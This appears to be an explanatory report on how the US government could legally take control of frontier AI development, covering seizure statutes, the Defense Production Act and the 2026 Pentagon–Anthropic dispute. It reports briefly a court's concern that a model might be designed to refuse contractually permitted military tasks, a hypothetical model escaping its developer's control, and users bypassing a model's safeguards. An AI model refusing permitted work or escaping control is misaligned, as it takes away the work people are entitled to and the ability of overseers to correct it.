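# How the United States government could come to lead a national AI project: legal and institutional routes

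## What would count as a government-led national AI project?

A national AI project is an effort to build the most capable AI systems in which the federal government decides the aims, pace and use of the work. In the United States, private companies currently do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies, often called frontier developers because they train the most capable models, raise their own money and choose their own research, and the government is mainly a customer. In a national project, the government would take over the main decisions but would not have to take over the companies, though the two are often confused.

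### Ownership, control, money and exclusion

Arrangements for AI development differ in who owns the developer, who decides what it builds, who pays, and whether anyone else may build the same thing. The government can control a project without owning the company that does the work. In the 1960s Grumman, a private aircraft company, built the Apollo lunar module in its own plant on Long Island. NASA set the specification, paid for the work and decided when the craft flew, while Grumman's shareholders kept their company. Conversely, if the Treasury bought most of an AI developer's stock but took no voting rights, it would own the company but have no say over the next training run. The government shareholdings in AI companies that are being discussed would therefore not, by themselves, create a national project.

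A national AI project is government-led if the government controls it, and control comes in degrees. An official who can only block the release of a finished model controls one late decision, while one who can tell the developer what to train next, on how many chips and for whose use, controls the project. In between is soft nationalisation, in which government control grows through contracts, orders and rules while the developer stays privately owned. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect federal involvement to begin modestly, with help on security at AI companies, money for computing infrastructure and export controls on chips, and they noted that some of this was already happening. None of those steps makes a national project. A workable test is whether officials could order a developer to do something plainly against its commercial interest, such as giving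 half its chips to a military system, and expect it to comply as a matter of course.

Funding matters mostly because of the scale. Barnett and Scher estimate that federal spending on the Manhattan Project and on Apollo each peaked at about half a percent of GDP. The same share of a roughly $30 trillion economy is about $150 billion a year, and no agency has that much uncommitted money. The government could have companies pay for much of the project, but they would then keep some power to refuse the government's demands.

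A federal laboratory that trained its own models would count as a national project even if OpenAI and Google kept developing theirs. A project that absorbed or banned them would be a monopoly and would need much more legal authority. Barnett and Scher think a successful project probably has to prevent unauthorised development, by taking in friendly developers and blocking hostile ones. This follows from the project they have in mind, which races for a lead over every other country and tries to keep it. A government that only wanted a capable model for its own agencies would have much less reason to shut down other developers.

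### Three routes

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They consider a US project likely but too dangerous to attempt. They name three ways the government could start one: nationalising domestic developers, creating its own independent project, or setting up a public-private partnership.

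Nationalisation means that the government acquires the companies, or a controlling share of them, along with their staff contracts, models and computing equipment. The government gets a working frontier developer on the first day, provided the researchers stay. In an independent project, the government builds a public rival to the companies, perhaps as a new agency or as a government corporation, which is a company that Congress creates for a public task. The government doesn't take anyone's property, but it has to compete for staff and chips with firms that already have both. In a partnership, the companies keep their owners and agree to share funding, work or direction with the government. A partnership is the easiest of the three to start but the hardest to classify, because whether it counts as government-led depends on the terms.

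| Route | Who owns the developer | Who decides what it builds | Who pays | May others build too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised developers | The government | The government | The Treasury buys the companies; sales may cover some later costs | Yes, if the takeover leaves any outside and no law stops them |
| Independent public project | The government | The government | The Treasury | Yes, unless a separate law stops them |
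| Public-private partnership | The companies | Whoever the agreement names | Both, in agreed shares | Yes, unless a separate law stops them |

The entries in the last column are nearly identical. No route excludes competitors on its own, so a government that wanted exclusivity would have to pursue it separately.

Barnett and Scher offer these three routes as examples, and elsewhere in the same agenda they add "government-led coalitions". They leave open whether a project would centralise all frontier work, champion one developer or keep several teams within it. A project could also move from one route to another. They ask how a partnership formed to preserve an American lead might turn into full nationalisation once the government wanted a decisive military advantage. They leave the legal means for each route to further research.

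### What the Constitution requires

Whichever route a government took, it would run into the same few rules.

Congress makes the laws, and the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Congress usually sets up and funds a programme in two steps. An authorising statute creates the programme or agency and lists its powers, and an appropriation then supplies money for a stated purpose, often one year at a time. A president who wanted a $150 billion project would need both, or existing statutes that allowed it and existing accounts that could fund it.

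The president executes the laws and commands the armed forces. He can tell agencies by executive order how to use the powers they already have, but he cannot appropriate money or repeal a statute that way. An order that binds private companies must be based on an Act of Congress or the president's own constitutional powers.

When the government takes private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, which courts normally measure as fair market value. The amendment does not itself authorize officials to take the property, so they need legal authority from another source.

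The major questions doctrine limits how agencies can use old statutes for new purposes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and it refused to read a little-used section of the Clean Air Act as permission to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. An agency that tried to take charge of the AI industry under a general phrase in a decades-old law would face the same objection. The justices disagree about how much force the doctrine has when a president invokes national security or foreign affairs, as a president defending an AI project most likely would.

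### The 2024 recommendation to Congress

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally proposed the idea to Congress in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. Its 12 members voted unanimously to submit the report, which made 32 recommendations and listed the ten they considered most important. In the first of those ten, the commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

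Their definition of AGI is loose. In a single sentence, they define it as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and say these systems surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different thresholds that could be reached years apart, and a funded programme would have to choose one.

The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding to match, with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Multiyear authority matters because a company will hesitate to build a data centre for a customer whose money might stop at the next annual appropriation. They also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority rating for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders ahead of all others.

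This proposal is a partnership under the four questions, despite its wartime name. The companies would stay in private hands and the Treasury would pay them. The recommendation contains nothing about stopping other developers, and very little about who would decide what the contractors built. The programme would count as a national project if the contracts gave federal officials that decision, but it would be a subsidy if they only bought more computing capacity for companies already racing one another. The commissioners did not specify an amount of funding. They can only advise, and Congress has not created the programme.

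### Where things stood in late November 2026

No national AI project exists, and the frontier developers remain private companies. The federal initiatives that sound closest to a national project are the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research through the Energy Department's laboratories, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), and the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with six companies on controls and audits.

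On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that the old one has in federal law. An "SI" programme in a government document may therefore involve ordinary software. Researchers such as Barnett and Scher use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that substantially surpasses people in every strategically important activity.

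According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. But Trump gave his science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition, and the adviser must consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. Only Congress can enact such a change, and doing so could alter the reach of every law that relies on the current definition, including any that a future project relied on.

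On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, also lists as members Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump wants the group to keep the country ahead in AI and to consult widely, including with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. Clayton is also responsible for planning responses to "SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Force must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

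The administration has disclosed no budget or legal powers for the Force. Its known membership also looks wrong for a body about to build anything, because it includes neither the energy secretary, whose department oversees the national laboratories, nor the White House budget director. For now it is a coordinating committee. But it brings together intelligence, defence and competition officials, so someone there could plausibly draft a plan for a national project, and the February report is the first obvious occasion for one to appear.

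A later step supports the same conclusion. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's group and protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying in the announcement that AI development "will continue to be powered by American innovators". This is weak evidence about long-term intentions, but an official preparing a takeover would be unlikely to say this.

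The larger change came in the elections of 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported the result from Associated Press race calls. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Three House races were still open on 25 November, when The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) gave the count. The new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027.

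Those majorities are large, but Democrats still cannot legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) pointed out. Trump can also veto whatever passes. Before the election he promised to "veto everything", though he later said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would need 31 more votes than their confirmed total in the House and 11 Republican votes in the Senate.

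Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, any route that needs a new statute will require a bargain between him and a Congress led by his opponents. This most affects nationalisation and the creation of a new public body. A president could begin without such a bargain by using existing statutes, so what those statutes permit matters more than it would under a friendly Congress. He would still depend on the new majorities for funding, and their committees can open an investigation without his approval.

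## Can the president seize an AI company without Congress?

A president probably has no independent constitutional power to take over an AI developer. A few old statutes allow seizures, and one of them doesn't require a war. But Congress wrote them for factories, mines and radio stations, and a president could use them more easily to take buildings and machines than to take over a working AI company.

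### The steel seizure of 1952

The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which grew out of a labour dispute during the Korean War. In December 1951 the steelworkers' union gave notice that it would strike when its contracts expired at the end of the month. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, but the board's recommendations did not settle it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. Truman believed a strike would cut off steel for weapons, so a few hours before it was due to begin he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

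Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Truman's order allowed the companies to keep paying dividends, while Sawyer set wages and working conditions. The companies would get their mills back once he decided government operation was no longer necessary. This was a seizure rather than a nationalisation because the owners kept title throughout.

Truman could have tried using existing statutes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 provided for a board of inquiry, a 60-day injunction against the strike, 20 more days for a ballot on the employers' final offer, and then a report to Congress. Two other laws allowed the government to take property, but only on conditions that Truman's lawyers admitted he had not met. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), whose seizure clause Congress let lapse in 1953. The lawyers called that clause "much too cumbersome,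 involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. They instead argued from the Constitution, citing the president's executive power, his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and his command of the armed forces.

A district judge blocked Truman's seizure of the mills on 30 April, and an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May and ruled against Truman on 2 June. The vote was 6–3, according to Annenberg Classroom, a civics-education site. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that neither an Act of Congress nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to seize the mills. He wrote that commanding the army did not entitle a president to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

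Justice Robert Jackson agreed but wrote separately, and lawyers now use his opinion more than Black's. He sorted presidential actions into three categories by what Congress had done:

1. When Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president has all his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate. Courts would presume that a seizure of this kind was valid.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he has only his own to rely on. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result tends to depend on events and on whether Congress stays passive.
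3. When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its lowest. A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no say in the matter.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had already set procedures for the government to seize a plant that refused its orders, condemn property it needed, and handle a strike that threatened the whole economy, but Truman had followed none of them. In 1947, Congress had also rejected a proposal to give presidents a general power to seize strike-bound industries, with the House voting against it by more than three to one.

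### An order to take over a developer

Suppose a president orders the secretary of defense to take possession of a frontier AI developer, including its offices, data centres and model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). He tells the executives to keep managing it for the United States. He cites a national emergency and his duty to defend the country, but no statute.

A president who seized an AI company while ignoring Congress's seizure laws would probably lose in court for the same reason Truman did. The president's lawyers could reasonably argue that Congress has been silent on such a seizure, because the 1947 vote concerned strikes and there is no strike here. But Jackson's objection went beyond that vote. He thought Congress had already covered industrial seizures in its own laws, including one, still in force, on plants that refuse military orders. Justice Felix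 Frankfurter, also in the Supreme Court majority, counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had provided for seizures of production, transport, communications or storage facilities, each time with limits.

The government's better argument would be that an AI emergency might leave Congress too little time to legislate. Frankfurter assumed that shutdowns in basic industries give Congress enough warning, and the steel dispute had run for more than three months. But if a developer lost control of a model and refused to shut down its servers, officials might have only hours. Frankfurter deliberately left open whether a president could order a short, explicitly temporary seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Such an order would stand a better chance than an open-ended takeover, but it would be too short for a national project, which would need years.

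Even an unlawful seizure might give the government something it could keep. Truman had to give up the steel mills after 55 days, but a government that held a developer's servers for that long could copy the weights, and the company could never be sure that every copy had been deleted. A judge who understood this might act within days. In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies should wait and sue for money. The justices disagreed, partly for two reasons that an AI developer could argue more forcefully: the damage from government operation of a going business is hard to measure, and earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything after an unlawful taking.

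Justice William Douglas reasoned that even a week's seizure is a taking that the government must pay for, and that only the branch able to raise the money can authorise the seizure or make it lawful afterwards. No other justice signed his opinion, so it is weaker authority than Black's. It may matter more politically, because from January 2027 a president who seized a company before seeking approval would be seeking it from a Congress controlled by Democrats.

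### Wartime seizures and who paid for them

Truman's lawyers relied heavily on what earlier presidents had done. Their chief example was the North American Aviation plant in California, which President Roosevelt seized on 9 June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war. By Frankfurter's count, this seizure seems not to have rested on a statute. It is about the closest thing to a peacetime seizure on the president's own authority, but the Supreme Court gave it almost no weight. Frankfurter found that existing law sanctioned three of Roosevelt's 12 seizures before June 1943 and that six others followed the declaration of war. He thought the remaining three, made between June and December 1941, were too few to establish a presidential power. Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general in June 1941, refused to treat North American as a precedent.

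Congress supplied a firmer basis for seizures in June 1943 with the War Labor Disputes Act, which covered plants, mines and facilities equipped to produce things useful to the war. In 1944 Roosevelt used wartime powers against Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company whose chairman, Sewell Avery, had defied federal labour rulings. Soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office in April, and in December the army took over Ward properties in several cities. Ward objected that the act didn't apply because the company sold goods and didn't produce them. A district judge agreed in January 1945, but an appeals court reversed him that June, and the dispute ended without a Supreme Court decision on the point. Even with a seizure statute, then, a president may have to persuade a judge that it covers the business in question, and an AI developer would start with an objection similar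 to Ward's.

The government also had to compensate owners when Congress had permitted a seizure. In May 1943 it took over most of the country's coal mines to avert a national strike. It required mine officials to act as its agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property". Pewee Coal, a small operator, got its mine back in October and sued for its losses. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the temporary seizure was a taking under the Fifth Amendment, even though the company had never lost title to the mine.

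The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 during the seizure, and a lower court had awarded it $2,241.26, mostly for wage concessions that a federal board had ordered. Black and three colleagues thought that a government running a business should take the profits and bear the losses, even if the owner would have lost more by running it himself. Justice Stanley Reed thought the government owed only for losses it had caused. The remaining four would have awarded nothing, because Pewee had not shown that the seizure cost it anything. Reed's vote decided the case, so his narrower rule is the safer guide to what the government would owe.

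For an AI developer, the difference could run to billions of dollars. If a company was spending far more on computing than it earned, the Treasury would bear those losses under Black's rule from the day officials took possession. Reed warned about this problem with unprofitable railroads and coal mines. Under his rule, the government would compensate the company for the customers it drove away and the contracts it broke, but not for losses the company would have made anyway. Under either rule, the usual starting point is the reasonable value of using the property, which is hard to determine for a company that investors value mainly for what it may build later.

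### The seizure laws still in force

Four laws still in force come up most often in discussions of presidential seizure. Two let the president occupy a plant after its owner refuses an order. Section 706 of the Communications Act covers radio and wire networks, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers property in which foreigners have an interest.

| Law | Does it need a war? | Does it need a refused order? | What can the president do? |
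|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | No | Yes | Occupy and operate a plant, mine or other facility |
| Title 10, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | Yes, or an imminent one | Yes | Occupy a manufacturing plant and produce goods there |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Not for radio; war or a threat of war for wire | No | Close communications facilities or put them to government use |
| IEEPA, 50 U.S.C. 1701–1702 | No, but it needs a declared emergency over a foreign threat | No | Block or control dealings in property with a foreign interest |

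The president's most usable power for a takeover comes from the Selective Service Act, which Congress passed in 1948. The power is now in the U.S. Code section titled *Utilization of industry*. The president first decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. He then places an order with a company that can make them or could readily convert to doing so. The company must put the order ahead of its other work. If it refuses or fails to deliver, he may take immediate possession of its facilities and operate them to produce what the government needs. Wilful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison.

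Before placing an order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days, during which either chamber can disapprove it. Orders for frontier AI work would normally exceed that sum. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber cannot veto executive action, so the power to disapprove is probably void, but the notice and waiting requirements may well survive. A president could try to avoid both requirements with a smaller order. The statute does not tie the size of the facility to the size of the order, so a company's refusal to deliver a $20 million military model could in theory allow the president to seize a data centre worth many times that, though a judge would probably suspect a pretext.

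The 1948 law fits software poorly in other ways. A model that Congress had funded only for military use might qualify, but a general-purpose system for the whole government would not. It is also unclear whether a model is an "article" or a "material". Congress listed "services" alongside materials and facilities in the DPA but left them out of the 1948 law, which weakens the government's case if it wants access to a model running on the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, found a similar mismatch in the DPA, whose main powers of compulsion Congress designed for steel mills and tank factories. Whether officials can use the DPA to force a contract on a developer is a separate question from whether they can occupy its premises.

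The Title 10 power, in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section, is narrower. Older articles cite it as section 2538, its number until January 2022. The president can use it only in wartime or when war is imminent, and only after a refusal. It covers a "plant" equipped to manufacture arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces, or one that could readily become such a plant. "Necessary supplies" might include software. The word "manufacture" is a bigger obstacle, because it fits a factory assembling AI servers much better than the company training models on them.

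### Whether a "plant" includes a data centre or model weights

A data centre is probably a "facility" under the Selective Service Act, because the phrase "plant, mine, or other facility" is broad enough to include a building full of machines that use power to make a product. Title 10 has no such catch-all, so the government would have to argue that training or running a model is manufacturing.

The 1948 law also limits seizure to the facilities "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order. AI developers depend heavily on data centres owned by cloud companies. If Anthropic refused an order while its models ran in an Amazon data centre, the government would have to argue that the servers Anthropic rents count as Anthropic's facility, or place an order with Amazon and seize the data centre only if Amazon refused.

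The laws are hardest to apply to model weights. Officials who occupied a data centre would hold the machines storing the weights, but both laws call the payment "rental", which implies that the government uses the property temporarily and then returns it. Keeping a copy of the weights afterwards would be closer to taking them permanently, which neither law mentions. A court might still allow officials to run the model on site to fill the refused order, but they would have much less legal basis for using the weights to train a successor.

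Neither law forces the staff to stay. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, thinks a seized data centre could be back in use within weeks if the new operator knew how to run it. He is much less hopeful about the research, because much of the knowledge it depends on is held by a small number of people, who can leave for a competitor and often don't need the money. This is one insider's judgment, and no AI company has been seized, but it suggests that a president could win in court and still not end up with a company that can do frontier research.

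### Communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act, codified as *War powers of President*, has looser triggers. To use its radio powers, the president need only proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve American neutrality. An old Justice Department opinion concluded that the president could use this power to take over the country's radio stations, with just compensation to the owners. The wire provisions date from the weeks after Pearl Harbor, when the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) supported extending the section to wire communications during war or a threat of war.

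This would help a president who wanted to disconnect a developer, since data centres are of little use to customers without network links, but it would not help him much in running one. The section also covers rules for "devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", and computers do emit some. But it lets the president suspend the communications regulator's own rules about such devices, and it would be very hard to argue that this includes a power to train AI models.

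### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, is the most tempting of the four because the president can use it without a war or a refused order. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit many kinds of dealings, including the use and transfer of property, so long as a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in the property.

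A lawyer could argue that those words permit a takeover. If a foreign fund owned shares in a developer, the president might claim that the fund had an interest in the company's computers, and that he could therefore direct and compel their use. This argument isn't absurd on a literal reading, but the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes it much harder to defend.

President Trump had used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country, citing the power it gives the president to "regulate" importation. On 20 February 2026 six Supreme Court justices ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress had listed many specific powers in IEEPA without mentioning tariffs or duties, and that it used explicit terms when it did delegate tariff powers. He added that no earlier president had found such a power in the act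 in nearly half a century. He described the listed powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce.

The same reasoning works against a seizure. IEEPA's general list contains no power to take possession of a business and operate it, while the Selective Service Act grants one explicitly. Frankfurter's 16 examples show that when Congress wanted presidents to seize businesses, it said so and set limits. Since the court did not read "regulate" to include tariffs, it is unlikely to read "direct and compel" to let the government run an AI company.

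The ruling is less sweeping on emergencies in general. Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress for very large powers, has no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case, and the other three justices dissented. Roberts also relied on the fact that the Constitution gives peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, and he acknowledged that presidents have some independent power in foreign affairs. Government lawyers would argue that securing a dangerous AI system from a foreign enemy is closer to that power than taxing imports is. They might persuade some justices to uphold a narrow order, such as one freezing a foreign investor's dealings with a developer or stopping a transfer of model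 weights abroad, because IEEPA was written for that kind of action.

Narrow orders can still put a company under a lot of pressure, and they are difficult for Congress to undo. To end an IEEPA emergency over the president's objection, Congress would have to pass a law over his veto, and the Democrats lack the votes to do that.

### Control that never reaches a court

All of these limits depend on somebody suing. Jackson noted that earlier administrations had claimed broad inherent powers but had usually taken care to avoid a court test. An AI company may be just as reluctant to go to court. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a 2026 case in which the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, after officials came to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic thought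 the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. It remained unclear which official, if any, had the legal authority to decide.

The developers want federal help with chips, electricity, permits and contracts, so a company may decide that a lawsuit would hurt it more than complying. *Youngstown* would protect only a developer willing to go to court. A president who got his way like this over one release would have far less control than if he ran the company, but he would have gained some without a seizure, a statute or a payment.

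## What can the Defense Production Act force a developer to do?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) almost certainly lets the government require an AI developer to serve it ahead of other customers. It might also let the government override a developer's usage restrictions, or claim much of the computing capacity a company sells. It is less likely to let the government make a developer train a different model. No court has ruled on any of these demands. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, but then punished the company under other laws.

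### The Act's main powers

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I contains its powers to compel companies. The main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), lets the president require that defence contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of those contracts by any company he finds capable, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs.

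| Power | What the government can do | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Have its order filled before a company's other work | Yes |
| Compelled acceptance (Title I) | Make a capable company take a defence order | Yes |
| Allocation (Title I) | Direct how a company divides up materials, services or facilities | Yes |
| Funding (Title III) | Make loans, purchases and grants to expand production | Yes |
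| Information-gathering (Title VII) | Demand records and answers from companies | Yes |
| Liability shield (Title VII) | Protect companies from damages for obeying an order under the Act | No |
| Foreign investment review (Title VII) | Block foreign purchases of American companies | No |

A priority order is rated either DO or DX. DO-rated orders go ahead of unrated ones, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves DX, the rating that the U.S.-China commission wanted for AI in 2024, for a few programmes of the highest urgency. Suppliers pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so a DX order for a data centre would get priority at American makers of transformers and cooling equipment, though not at a chip factory in Taiwan. The government still pays the supplier's usual price.

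A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, lets a company turn down a rated order in some cases. It can refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It can also refuse to supply something that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Commerce can override these exceptions by directing the company to accept the order. Wilfully refusing an order without a valid reason is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

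The allocation power is broader than the priority power, because officials can divide up a company's capacity even when there is no particular order to fill. They can tell a company to set some capacity aside for defence work, or limit its own use of a material. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper this way, and during the pandemic the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. But Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea.

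Title III lets the government offer money but not compel anyone. The government can lend to a company, commit to buying its output or install federally owned equipment in its plant. If a developer agreed, a president could therefore put government chips in its data centre without buying a stake in the company. Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly when spending this money. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the law as a general-purpose tool that both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. But the sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier AI project. One Pentagon investment under the Act, listed by Newsroom America in September 2026, gave $11.4 million to a maker of satellite amplifiers. A year of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about 13,000 times as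 much.

President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power on AI in October 2023, when his Executive Order 14110 required companies training the largest models to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called even that overreach, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's order makes it harder for a developer to claim that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But it only required companies to report information, so it is a poor precedent for telling them what to sell or build.

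### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

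In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum giving the department 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to military systems and the second implies that it is essential to them. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

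The next day the administration chose to exclude Anthropic. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. But Hegseth also announced that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the changeover. Neither man cited a law requiring Anthropic to do so. Negotiations also continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Amodei by email, "I think we are very close here".

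Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage them. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic filed separate challenges on 9 March in the California court and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, and the courts reached opposite results.

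In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them, and that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a risk. She also cited the DPA threat as evidence against the government, reasoning that if Hegseth had really feared sabotage, he would not have proposed declaring the company essential to national security a few days earlier.

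In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement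 of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings are in effect because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation and the related actions by other agencies, while the Pentagon can use the second to keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case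 because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

A supply-chain designation can't force a company to supply anything. It takes away customers, and a company willing to lose them can keep refusing. But the losses can be large. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, the Pentagon can similarly threaten any AI supplier that builds limits into its models. In its rehearing petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now reaches every government contractor. The Pentagon's defenders think some such pressure is legitimate. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First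 Policy Institute, argues that a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful military uses.

Hegseth never issued the DPA order, so the legal analysis of what it could have done is still mostly argument. Whether the Act can force a developer to comply depends heavily on what the government asks for.

### First place in the queue

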